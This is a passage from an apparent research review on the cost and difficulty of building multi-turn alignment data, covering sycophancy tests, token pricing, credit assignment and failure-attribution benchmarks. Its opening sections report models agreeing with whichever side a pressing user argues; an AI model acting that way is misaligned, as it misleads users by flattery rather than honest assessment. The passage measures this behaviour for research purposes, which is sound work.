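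One study tested 13 models in Brazilian Portuguese on 38 topics, ranging from vaccine safety to a wealth tax. In one condition, the simulated user kept asking for the model's opinion and pressed harder each time. In the other, the user never asked for an opinion but argued a side more forcefully in each round. Every topic was tested with a user who supported a claim, one who opposed it and one who was undecided. The study classed a model as sycophantic on a topic only if it ended up agreeing with both the supporter and the opponent, because giving way to one good argument is reasonable, while giving way to both sides suggests that the model is following the user.

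The median model was sycophantic on 50% of topics under direct questioning and 79% under debate. The abstract reports a two- to threefold increase, but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. The rate rose for 12 of the 13 models, including Llama 4 Maverick, from 34% to 95%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 21% to 87%. It fell only for Kimi K2, from 32% to 24%. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 8% in both conditions. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that training determines how easily a model gives in, which is plausible, although they did not compare training methods.

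Both conditions lasted five turns. The comparison therefore shows the effect of sustained argument and can't show the effect of length alone.

In a smaller analysis of 300 of the conversations, the researchers had the judge classify every reply, not just the last. Under direct questioning, the share of replies that sided with a user who had taken a position rose from 22% in the first turn to 71% in the fifth. Under debate, it rose from 41% to 78%. Fewer than a third of the conversations kept the same verdict throughout. A test that stopped after one reply would have missed much of this behaviour, especially under direct questioning.

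Even so, the simulated user pushes harder in every round, so the number of rounds and the pressure increase together. To separate their effects, someone would have to run conversations in which the user chats pleasantly for four rounds and argues only in the fifth. Bisconti and colleagues found that agents made unsafe changes less often when the risky request came in the first message than when it came after several ordinary ones, but the requests differed between those groups, so this is suggestive at best.

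### How system cards divide their tests

System cards, the reports that the leading companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks, now cover conversations and agents as well as single prompts.

Anthropic reports single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes updating one of its test suites so that the multi-turn evaluations keep up with changing threats. Such updates take work and make earlier results harder to compare with later ones. The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports high rates of harmless responses to single-turn harmful requests, then discusses multi-turn behaviour separately.

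The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why it is useful to separate single-turn and multi-turn results. Anthropic found that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, yet performed about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in multi-turn testing, so neither score could have replaced the other. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a separate chapter on agents. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews that card section by section.

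OpenAI groups its results more by where the test material came from. For GPT-5.2, it reports results on conversations that represent difficult cases from real use of its products. It introduced this set because models already scored close to the maximum on its older standard tests. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again uses challenging requests from real use, along with requests from people it asked to attack the model. It also reports progress on serious cases where the danger emerges from the wider context and no single request is explicitly harmful. That description could fit either a long conversation or one long message.

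At these companies, single prompts are one part of a larger set of tests. Outsiders can't download the private conversations, so they have to work mostly with the public lists.

### From tests to training data

Convenient tests can explain why training data is single-turn only if the format passes from the tests to the training data. Shared seed prompts are the easiest connection to document. Röttger and colleagues note that QHarm, a test made of harmful questions, comes entirely from the harmlessness data that Anthropic collected for training. The BeaverTails collections were likewise used to build both a test, CoSafe, and a training set, MINT-Safe. But QHarm took its questions from training data, not the other way around. Shared seeds explain why tests and training data look alike, but they don't show that the tests came first.

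Judge models may also link single-prompt tests to single-turn training data. Developers use them both to grade tests and to filter training data, and a judge that evaluates one prompt and one reply can do either job without modification. A team that already trusts such a judge has a reason to generate data in that format. That teams act on this reason is an inference from convenience, and confirming it would take a record of a team's decisions.

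The strongest version of the explanation is that teams put their effort into data that can improve a test score. In some documented cases, tests have shaped data this way. Kutasov and colleagues built one of their training sets to resemble Anthropic's tests of autonomous tool use. SmolTalk's builders chose three-round conversations after training on multi-turn data had improved MT-Bench scores, a choice the explanation predicts.

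If a safety test influenced the training data, a good score on it is weaker evidence about situations the model hasn't encountered, so readers need to know how tests and training are related. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised the card's alignment section to clarify which tests it had built after training and to explain how one of them, a honeypot that tempts the model to misbehave, relates to the training.

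None of these cases shows a developer deciding against multi-turn safety data because it wouldn't improve test scores. The tests and the training data could both have taken their single-turn format from the early instruction datasets, in which case neither caused the other. The recent growth of agentic training data doesn't show that tests shaped the data either. PrivacyAlign and *Reassembling Distributed Risk* both appeared in 2026, after the surge in agent tests, but developers were also selling agents by then, and the failures they saw in those products could have prompted the new data.

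Saturation should make the effect of tests easier to see. Once a model answers nearly every prompt on a list correctly, another thousand examples of the same kind can't raise its score by much. If scores influence what developers work on, companies whose single-prompt tests are nearly saturated should already be putting a larger share of their effort into conversations and agents than teams that still use the older public lists.

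## What longer conversations cost to generate and judge

Cost is the easiest of the four explanations to check, because model providers publish their prices. They charge by the token, with a higher rate for output than for input. A longer conversation requires more of both, but input grows much faster because each model has to process the whole conversation so far before it adds the next message.

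### Re-reading grows with the square of the length

Suppose a turn-by-turn simulation runs for $T$ rounds, with $u$ tokens in each user message and $a$ in each reply. The user simulator and the assistant together write $T(u+a)$ tokens. In round $t$, the simulator first reads the finished rounds, which hold $(t-1)(u+a)$ tokens. The assistant then reads the same text plus the new user message. Over the whole conversation, the two models read

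$$R(T) = (u+a)\,T(T-1) + uT$$

tokens. With $u=100$, $a=400$ and $T=10$, they read 46,000 tokens and write 5,000. For one exchange, the figures are 100 and 500. Ten rounds therefore take ten times the writing and 460 times the reading.

The bill grows less than that because reading a token costs less than writing one. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) lists the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, which match OpenAI's *Flagship models* price table. At these rates, one exchange costs 0.062 cents and the ten-round conversation costs 1.52 cents, or 24.5 times as much.

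Prompt caching narrows the gap. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate to re-read text a model has already processed, and 25% more than the normal rate to store it the first time. The simulator and the assistant have different instructions, so each needs its own cache. Together they store 9,100 tokens over the ten rounds and re-read the other 36,900 at the low rate. The conversation then costs 0.90 cents, or 14.5 times as much as one exchange.

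The table gives the cost of 100,000 examples at these prices and at those that OpenAI lists for the newer GPT-6 Luna.

| | Tokens read per example | Tokens written per example | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 100 | 500 | $62 | $26 |
| Ten separate exchanges | 1,000 | 5,000 | $620 | $260 |
| Ten-round conversation, no caching | 46,000 | 5,000 | $1,520 | $710 |
| Ten-round conversation, caching | 46,000 | 5,000 | $901 | $401 |

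It is arguably fairer to compare a ten-round conversation with ten separate exchanges, since both contain ten replies to learn from. In that comparison, making each message respond to the one before it adds about 45% to the GPT-5.6 Luna bill with caching and 145% without. Because of the squared term, reading eventually costs more than writing, starting at seven rounds without caching and at 39 with it.

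The calculation leaves out several factors, most of which lower the relative cost of long conversations. A simulated user and a model that writes a single user message both need instructions. If those instructions take 1,000 tokens, the uncached ratio falls from 24.5 to 21. Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output. If both models reason for 500 tokens before every message and then discard the reasoning, the ratio falls to about 15 without caching and 11.5 with it, because this cost grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Minimum cache lengths have the opposite effect. If a provider cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens, the cached ratio would rise slightly, from 14.5 to about 15.

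Longer conversations also add waiting time. OpenAI halves its prices for work that customers submit in batches. A single-turn pipeline needs two batches, one for all the user messages and one for all the replies. Ten-round conversations need 20, and each batch can start only after the previous one finishes.

### Falling prices

Prices have dropped so quickly that the ratios now matter less. According to a user's table in *20% price reduction for GPT 5.6 Sol* (VeitB, 2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the price of GPT-5.6 Luna fell to a fifth of its earlier level on 30 July 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna at half that reduced price for reading and less than half for writing. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company attributed the lower prices to improvements in how it runs and caches its models. The price of the uncached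 ten-round conversation fell from 7.6 cents to 0.7 cents in under two months.

Over the same period, the cost of a long conversation relative to a single exchange rose slightly, from 24.5 to 27.3 times, because the price of writing fell faster than the price of reading. A team with a fixed budget therefore gives up at least as many single exchanges for each long conversation as it did before. But cost is much less of a concern for a team that needs a fixed amount of data, since it can generate 100,000 ten-round conversations for about $400. At the low end of Lambert's estimate, one human judgement costs $1, as much as generating about 250 of these conversations.

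Cheap models may not write good enough conversations. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs exactly 100 times as much as GPT-6 Luna for every kind of token, so the same 100,000 conversations would cost about $40,000. Many university groups couldn't afford that, but it is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. A project can also start with fewer conversations. The advice chats that improved Claude's conduct in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments came to about 3 million tokens, which GPT-6 Astra could write for $150, not counting drafts and rewrites.

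### Judging once or after every round

Judging follows similar arithmetic. A judge model that reads the finished transcript once takes in $T(u+a)$ tokens, or 5,000 in the worked example. A judge that stops after every round to assess the latest reply has to read

$$(u+a)\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

tokens, or 27,500. If each verdict takes 100 tokens to write, one verdict on a single exchange costs 0.022 cents at GPT-5.6 Luna's prices. One verdict on the whole transcript costs five times as much. Ten separate verdicts cost 30 times as much, or 13 times with caching.

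A developer could also have the judge read the conversation once and give all ten verdicts, which would cost ten times as much as judging one exchange. The judge would then have read the whole conversation before assessing the early replies, and might mark one down for missing something that only came out later.

Nogueira and colleagues used the first two methods in their tests of sycophancy. The judge read each conversation once for the main results and five times for the smaller turn-by-turn analysis, where each reading covered only the text up to the turn being judged.

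### Two bills that point in opposite directions

Their paper includes a cost estimate that assumes four characters per token. It covers 228 conversations for each tested model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated user and Qwen3.5-397B as the judge. These are seven of the 13 models.

| Tested model | Simulated user | Tested model's replies | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.94 | $28.70 | $0.95 | $45.59 |
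| Grok 4.2 | $21.66 | $18.68 | $1.33 | $41.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $28.57 | $10.28 | $1.87 | $40.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | $17.77 | $13.97 | $1.06 | $32.80 |
| Kimi K2 | $16.13 | $2.67 | $0.94 | $19.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $12.43 | $2.67 | $0.68 | $15.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $13.76 | $0.60 | $0.74 | $15.10 |
| All 13 models | $228.77 | $98.69 | $13.55 | $341.01 |

The simulated user accounts for 67% of the total cost and the judge for only 4%. The simulated user was Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, and it had to reread a long set of instructions and the growing conversation for each message. The judge was a much cheaper model and made one call per conversation. Judging every turn would have increased the judge's cost at most fivefold, adding up to $54, or 16%, to the total.

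The simulated user had the same job in every row, but it cost more than twice as much with Mistral Large 3 as with Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge's cost varies in much the same way, so the most likely explanation is that Mistral's conversations were longer. Longer assistant replies raise both costs because the simulated user and the judge have to read them.

The average conversation cost 11.5 cents, far more than in the worked example, mostly because Opus 4.6 costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Luna. Whether a cheaper simulated user is good enough depends on its task. When the tested model had no view on a topic, Opus 4.6 persuaded it in 84% of conversations, and Sabiazinho-4, a small Brazilian model, did so in 77%. The gap was about twice as wide when the tested model already held a view. A strong simulator is therefore most useful when the user has to talk the model out of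 a position, as in much safety data.

By contrast, judging cost far more than generation in *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a fixed budget for preference data is better spent on people or on models. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote short conversations turn by turn, with two candidate replies at the end of each, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose between the candidates. Generation cost $15.56, and judging cost $1,052.67.

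Judging cost more than generation mainly because the judge voted 32 times on every pair, with the candidates in random order, and the majority decided the result. The judge also wrote a short justification for each vote. In total, it wrote 1.3 billion tokens, compared with the generator's 24 million, and each of its tokens cost about six or seven times as much. With a single vote per pair, judging would have cost about $33, which is still twice the cost of generation.

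The length of the conversations, which had one to three turns, explains very little of this. Banerjee and colleagues also made a set of single-turn summaries, which cost $12.64 to generate and $2,111.78 to judge, twice as much again as judging the conversations. It is unclear whether the extra votes were worth the money. On the conversations, an average of 92% of the votes for each pair agreed with the majority, so one vote would usually have given the same label. A developer could ask for more votes only when the first few disagree.

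Longer conversations would still make this design more expensive. If the judge had read 5,000-token transcripts 32 times each and written justifications of the same length, the cost per pair would have risen from about one cent to five or six cents. Caching would avoid most of that increase, since the judge reads the same transcript for all 32 votes.

Nogueira and colleagues used an expensive simulated user and one cheap verdict, while Banerjee and colleagues used a very small generator and a large number of verdicts. Either team could have cut its costs by more than half without shortening any conversation.

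### Cheaper methods and what they give up

Careful engineering can also cut costs substantially. Gong and colleagues simulated a week in the lives of ten people for an estimated $6.83, compared with $102.69 for Concordia, an existing framework, starting from the same scenario. They removed model calls whose results were never used, compressed old history, and arranged prompts so that more of the text came from the cache. The two systems produced different events, so the comparison doesn't isolate efficiency, but the fifteenfold gap is large enough to allow for considerable error.

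One-pass generation avoids the re-reading because one model writes all 5,000 tokens of the ten-round conversation in a single call. At GPT-5.6 Luna's prices, this costs 0.60 cents, which is 40% of the price of simulation without caching and two thirds of the price with it. Caching alone therefore achieves most of the saving over uncached simulation.

*ToolACE-MT* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related but more careful method for conversations that involve tools. A model first plans two to five subtasks and writes a complete rough draft of the conversation, in which each request already contains everything the assistant needs. The pipeline then blanks out individual messages and has a model fill them in again. Some of the new messages add complications, such as a tool call that fails or a user who leaves out a detail the assistant has to ask for. Others repair inconsistencies,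 and a judge model decides whether each repair is better than the original. Finally, fixed rules and checker models filter out faulty conversations.

Zeng and colleagues made 8,000 conversations this way and another 8,000 by simulation, using GPT-4o and the same tools for both. The assembled conversations scored higher on measures of coherence and variety, and models trained on them did better in tests of multi-turn tool use. But they averaged 3.4 user messages, compared with 5.8 in the simulated ones, for almost the same number of tool calls. Zeng and colleagues regard this as efficient, which is reasonable if the aim is to complete the task. For alignment data it is a drawback, because the user has fewer chances to react to the assistant.

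Whoever writes a whole conversation at once also knows how it ends. Zeng and colleagues count this as an advantage, since an assistant in a simulation can't see the overall plan and may make choices that don't fit it. But a deployed model doesn't know how a conversation will end either. If the script ends with a harmful request, the scripted assistant may be wary of a harmless opening question, and a model that imitates it will learn to be suspicious without evidence.

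Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, still simulate the conversation but plan it first. They argue that writing a multi-turn tool conversation all at once is unreliable because a single mistake can ruin everything after it, and because each turn depends on what the tools returned earlier. Their pipeline first produces a blueprint with the user's goal, the actions that would achieve it and the expected result. Software runs the actions to confirm that they work, and a committee of models votes on whether the task makes sense. Failed blueprints go back for revision with an explanation of what went wrong.

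A simulated user, who knows the goal but not the available tools, then talks to an assistant. The pipeline keeps the conversation if the assistant makes the right changes and gives the right information. Catching bad tasks early saves the cost of simulating conversations for them. The drawback is that every task needs an end state that software can check. A program can check whether the agent with the brokerage account sold the index fund, but it can't check the five-turn chat about the same savings this way, because no record changes when a model reassures someone it should have warned.

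Checking also raises the cost of each conversation kept, because discarded ones cost just as much to generate. Banerjee and colleagues' filters removed about half of their generated conversations, even though these were short. Longer conversations are rejected more often if one bad round is enough to reject the whole conversation. If each round independently has a 95% chance of being acceptable, 95% of single exchanges survive but 60% of ten-round conversations do, and the cached ratio rises from 14.5 to about 23. The 95% is only an illustration, but some penalty of this kind applies to any pipeline that accepts or rejects whole conversations.

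The cheapest option is to take an existing conversation and generate only a new last reply. For the tenth reply in the worked example, the model reads 4,600 tokens and writes 400, which costs a little over twice as much as a single exchange. Meta did something similar in 2023, when it reused old dialogues to teach its chat models to remember instructions. But the earlier replies usually come from a different model, and the user can't respond to the new reply. The method is also limited to situations that somebody has already talked about.

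### Pipelines that finish too soon

Some generated conversations are short even when the developer wanted long ones. Cho, Jeong and Park (2026), in *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale*, argue that many pipelines for tool-use data implicitly favour "single-shot trajectories", in which the user makes one complex request and the assistant carries out the best sequence of tool calls. These are efficient but leave out the corrections and afterthoughts of a real conversation.

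They ran into this problem with their first pipeline, which generated tools, tasks and scoring rules, then had a strong model solve the tasks. The model tended to finish in as few turns as possible, which they call an efficiency trap. In the second version, they added a separate user simulator that is given the overall goal but asks for only one or two parts at a time and comments on each result. The average length rose from 12.8 to 21.8 turns.

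Much of that increase came from the new simulator having the user ask for more tasks in each conversation. The average number of tasks rose from 1.6 to 2.5, while the number of turns per task rose only from about 7.9 to 8.8.

This evidence is about tool use, and the same may not hold for safety data. Still, the trajectories in the first pipeline were short because its design rewarded finishing the task and gave no reason to continue the conversation, not because the budget was tight. A safety pipeline that asks for a harmful request and a good refusal has the same built-in stopping point, because the example is complete once the model has refused properly.

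### The number of possible conversations

Even if tokens were free, a developer would still have to decide which conversations to generate. Suppose the user can make one of $b$ kinds of move in each round. A conversation of $T$ rounds can then take $b^T$ courses. With $b=5$, the moves might be asking for facts, revealing something new, pushing back, flattering the model and asking for help with a task. On a single topic, there are then five possible single exchanges, 3,125 five-round conversations and almost 9.8 million ten-round ones. Five is a modest number of moves. *ToolDial* (2025), a dataset of conversations about using tools, defines 16 actions for the user and the system.

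With caching, $1,000 buys about 550,000 five-round conversations from GPT-6 Luna, enough to cover every course a conversation on one topic can take 175 times. The same money buys about 250,000 ten-round conversations, which cover at most 2.6% of the possible ten-round courses. Lower prices help little because each extra round multiplies the number of courses by five. A tenfold price cut pays for fewer than one and a half extra rounds at the same coverage.

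Most of these courses are probably redundant. A model that handles flattery followed by a request probably doesn't need a separate training example for every sequence of moves that could come before. If only the number of times each move appears mattered, and not the order, the 9.8 million ten-round courses would shrink to 1,001, or to 25 if only the last two moves mattered.

Nogueira and colleagues' turn-by-turn verdicts give this reply some support. Four possible verdicts over five turns allow 1,024 sequences, but three patterns account for about four fifths of the 289 conversations with a full set of verdicts. The verdict never changed in 31.5% of these conversations, went from neutrality or refusal in the first turn to agreement in the last in 26.6%, and went from neutrality or refusal to disagreement in 22.5%. However, the simulated users all kept pressing harder, so their moves varied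 less than they would in ordinary life. Four verdicts are also a coarse measure, and two conversations that both end in agreement may have needed different replies along the way.

Order can matter. In the conversation about the employer's shares, the request for a note to calm the spouse is worrying because the user has already revealed how much they have invested. If the request had come first, the model would have had less reason for concern. Both orders would count as the same mix among the 1,001.

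How much redundancy a developer can tolerate also depends on the purpose of the training. If the goal is good average behaviour, it makes sense to concentrate on the most common courses a conversation can take and ignore the rest. Safety training, however, has to deal with people who look for a course that nobody covered, and with the occasional vulnerable user who ends up on one by accident.

Generated data covers less than its size suggests, because models keep producing conversations that unfold in the same few ways. Banerjee and colleagues gave their generator a different invented persona for each conversation, but it still relied on a few templates, and they had to filter out many near-duplicates. Models trained on the data made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending. After that, more data helped little, and in one case it did harm. Banerjee and colleagues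 suspect that examples from one small generator and one judge soon stop adding new information, a problem that spending more on the same pipeline wouldn't fix.

Gong and colleagues measured the same tendency in simulated lives. When a model wrote each day's actions for all ten characters in one call, 73.5% of the actions were near-duplicates. Adding instructions aimed at the errors they had seen lowered this only to 62.8%. Their full simulation, which tracks what each character wants and knows, lowered it to 22.3%. The gap is wide, though they ran each method only once.

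One part of their solution would be easy to borrow. The model tended to choose actions that turned out well, even when instructed to consider setbacks. So the system has the model propose several ways an action might go, from good to bad, and picks one at random. When they removed the random choice in a 14-day trial, exact repetition rose from 2% to 8%. If a model chose a simulated user's reactions, that user might likewise thank the assistant and take its advice far too often. *ToolDial* deals with this even more directly by sampling the sequence of actions first and then having GPT-4o write the words.

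If most of the courses a conversation can take are redundant, a few thousand well-chosen conversations might be enough, and 5,000 ten-round conversations from GPT-6 Luna cost about $20. If they aren't redundant, no realistic budget will cover them all, and developers have to rely on models applying what they learned from some conversations to others. Either way, the price of tokens doesn't explain why so much alignment data stops after one exchange.

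## How hard it is to label where a conversation goes wrong

A label on a whole five-turn conversation doesn't identify which of its five replies made it good or bad. Working out which step of a trajectory deserves the praise or blame for its outcome is called credit assignment. A single-turn exchange avoids this problem because it has only one reply, so a label on the exchange is also a label on the reply.

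### One label or many

Let $s_t$ be everything the model has in front of it at turn $t$, and $a_t$ the reply it gives. Suppose each reply has a true score $g(s_t,a_t)$. With process supervision, the developer knows the score of every reply in the training data. With outcome supervision, the developer knows only the total,

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} g(s_t,a_t).$$

When $T=1$, outcome labels and step labels are the same. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) also defines an intermediate case, in which labels arrive once every $k$ steps. Under its definitions, someone with only outcome labels sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. They can test a step only by checking whether trajectories with a good version of it end differently from trajectories with a bad one.

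The more a step affects the ending, the less data this takes. Suppose that omitting the warning in round three of the conversation about the employer's shares raises the chance of a bad ending from 50% to 80%. With about 40 conversations that include the warning and 40 that don't, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the omission raises the chance only to 52%, the developer needs about 10,000 of each. Many early mistakes probably have effects this small, since later replies can still repair them.

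### Judging a reply by what follows

Preference data usually ranks only the last reply. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, argue that collecting a separate comparison at every turn can introduce harmful biases, because the quality of a reply can change dramatically depending on what comes later.

Their example is a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. A direct answer usually looks better than a clarifying question, so a rater comparing the two may well choose the answer. The rater can't see how the user would have responded to the question, or how much better the next reply would have been. A rater can also approve a reply that causes trouble later. The congratulations in round three of the shares conversation read pleasantly, and the problem they cause appears only two rounds later.

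Lang and colleagues therefore ask for one preference between two finished conversations that start from the same prompt. Leaving out a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, they value a reply as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \Pr(\text{the finished conversation beats a rival's} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where the rival is a complete conversation by a model chosen for comparison. A developer who scores only the reply in isolation leaves out everything that happens between $a_t$ and the end.

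They prove that a training algorithm based on this value converges to a policy (a rule for choosing replies) that no other policy beats on average. The proof assumes that the possible states of a conversation are few enough to list in a table, which is never true of real conversations. It also assumes that preferences are symmetric, so that if raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, they prefer B to A the other 30%. The algorithm requires new conversations generated during training, so a fixed set of transcripts isn't enough. An approximate version, which the proof doesn't cover, did beat single-turn methods when the team trained a language model to teach a simulated student.

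### Whether step labels are necessary

Labeling individual steps takes much more work than judging a whole conversation, so it matters whether training needs step labels at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, training doesn't need them.

Their method takes trajectories with only a total score and looks for a scoring function whose step scores add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step scores on a second batch of trajectories and trains on those as if someone had labelled them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average total that policy $\pi$ would earn, and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ the estimate from the fitted scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

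$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{G}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of trajectories, $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of candidate scoring functions, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The coverage term $C$ is the largest factor by which policy $\pi$ is more likely than the policy behind the data to reach a given situation and give a particular reply there.

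In the theorem, the error bound grows polynomially with conversation length rather than exponentially, but the growth is still steep. If everything else stays equal, going from one turn to ten multiplies the number of trajectories needed for the same guarantee by 1,000. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement may be lower.

The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step scores and lies between 0 and 1, that the true scoring function is among the candidates, and that the trajectories are independent samples from one fixed policy. It is also useful only if $C$ is reasonably small, which is difficult to achieve with conversations. In Lang and colleagues' dialogue set-up, the state at each turn contains the whole conversation so far. Only one history leads to any given final state, so covering every situation means covering every conversation. If the new policy is twice as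 likely as the old one to give a certain kind of reply at each turn, $C$ is 2 after one turn and at least 1,024 after ten.

Jia and colleagues avoid this explosion when many different histories lead to the same state. The shares conversation might roughly meet that condition if only the amount the user has invested, the warnings they have heard and how firmly they have decided matter. But someone has to know which facts matter before they can rely on this.

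Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees good estimates of a policy's overall performance but doesn't identify which reply was at fault. If every conversation has five rounds, adding 0.1 to every score in round three and subtracting 0.1 from every score in round four leaves all the totals unchanged, so no number of outcome labels could distinguish the two sets of scores. This is harmless if the developer only wants to train on whole conversations, but it is a serious problem for a pipeline that finds a bad reply and rewrites it, which was the step that mattered most in Anthropic's advice data.

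Developers who can restart a conversation from the middle can instead compare the average outcome after a particular reply with the average outcome from the same point under the policy's usual replies. Jia and colleagues prove that this difference, called the advantage, can serve as a step score, whichever policy continues the conversation. To score the round-three reply, a user simulator and the assistant would finish the conversation many times, with and without the warning. The developer no longer needs a person to assign blame, but does need a simulated user who reacts to the warning as a real user would, and a way to score the endings.

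### Finding the failing step in an agent's record

The best measurements of how well people and models assign blame come from teams of agents that failed at factual tasks. These cases are easier to label than most alignment data in one respect, because a known correct answer shows whether the run failed.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. Each run's label gives the agent responsible and the "decisive" step. A step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, the label gives the earliest.

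This definition is easier to meet than it sounds, because the imagined repair keeps the steps before the mistake and corrects both the mistake and every step after it. On that reading, the first mistake in almost any failed run is decisive, even one the agents would have recovered from by themselves.

Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per run. They often had to retrace what an agent had seen, for instance by visiting websites to check whether information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and the three discussed the uncertain ones to settle them.

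Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same job using three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading step by step until it saw a mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining log contained the mistake. Its accuracy at identifying the exact step ranged from 3.5% to 25.5%, depending on the method, the type of run and whether it knew the correct answer to the task. On the shorter runs, which have at most ten steps, reading the whole log at once did worse than random guessing, which would score 19%. Accuracy fell to nearly zero for all three methods on the longest runs, which have 93 to 130 steps.

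GPT-4o was much better at naming the responsible agent than at finding the exact step where the run went wrong. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in just over half the runs. It found the exact step more often when it went through the log piece by piece, but this takes about five times as many tokens.

#### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on the same data. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to identify the failing step. The models scored between 43% and 52% on the short runs and between 25% and 39% on the long ones.

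The figures for long runs are uncertain. They are consistent with a test set of 28 runs, in which a single run changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. Zheng and colleagues also give the average length of the long runs as 29 steps, while the full set averages 52, so they may have left out some of the longest runs.

Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes to pick out the failing step in seven small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. When asked, the largest model named the right step in at most 14% of short runs, but a probe on its activations found it in 48%. They conclude that models often encode the answer without stating it. That is plausible, but the probes were trained on the experts' labels and the models were not, so the probes could also have learned the experts' habits, such as a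 preference for early steps.

The step that looks worst is often not the one that started the trouble. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this downstream contamination. In one run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps in clumsy attempts to recover. A judge who looks for the most obvious error will choose one of those attempts. Likewise, in the shares conversation, the warm note to the worried spouse looks worse than the earlier missing warning.

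Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method first gives each step an error score, based on how much its internal representation differs from the patterns common across many failed runs. It then uses the model's attention to find the earlier steps that each later step draws on most, and passes part of the later step's score back to them. Passing scores back raised accuracy on the short runs from 39% to 48% but made almost no difference on the long ones. The method learns from failed runs without step labels, although the researchers used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

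*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentScope, a system that divides diagnosis into smaller questions. It turns the log into a graph of steps, noting each step's purpose and dependencies. It then checks separately for ten kinds of failure, such as needlessly repeating a step or stopping too early, and chooses the failure that best explains the bad outcome.

AgentScope, which looks for the step where a run went wrong, was tested on 303 runs that had originally succeeded, each altered with a fault that made it fail. With GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, a plain judge that read the whole run found the faulty step in about 2% to 4% of cases, and AgentScope found it in 28% to 31%. The same list of ten failure types guided both the inserted faults and AgentScope's checks, which gives AgentScope an advantage. On Who&When, where other people wrote the labels, AgentScope with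 GPT-5.1 did about as well as the same model reading step by step.

| Method on Who&When | Short runs | Long runs | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once | 13–14% | 4–5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15–26% | 7–9% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 with AgentScope | 25% | 22% | Bi and colleagues |
| Score passing with Qwen3.5-9B | 48% | 34% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
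| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |

The studies used different subsets of the runs, so small differences between rows mean little, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to explain that way. Even so, a developer who used the best of these methods to find and rewrite the bad step would rewrite the wrong one about half the time in short runs, and more often in long ones.

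Bi and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to the labels. They reviewed the cases where AgentScope and the experts disagreed, and found that in many of them the two had chosen different points in the same chain of events. A failure can start at one step, become visible at another and settle the outcome at a third. Who&When generally marks the step where the failure starts, while AgentScope looks for the step with the greatest effect on the result.

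### Experts who disagree about the cause

If a failure has several reasonable causes, asking for only one will make good answers look wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how often this happens. Their dataset, MP-Bench, has 289 runs from the same kinds of agents and tasks as Who&When. Of these, 169 average 33 steps and the other 120 average eight.

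Three experts with five to more than ten years of experience in AI labeled the runs. They were hired after interviews and a trial on sample logs. Each expert read every run alone and could mark any number of steps as causing failure. For each marked step, they explained the problem and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

All three experts marked only 16.2% of the steps that at least one of them marked. Exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%. These shares imply that when one expert marked a step, a randomly chosen second expert had also marked it about 48% of the time.

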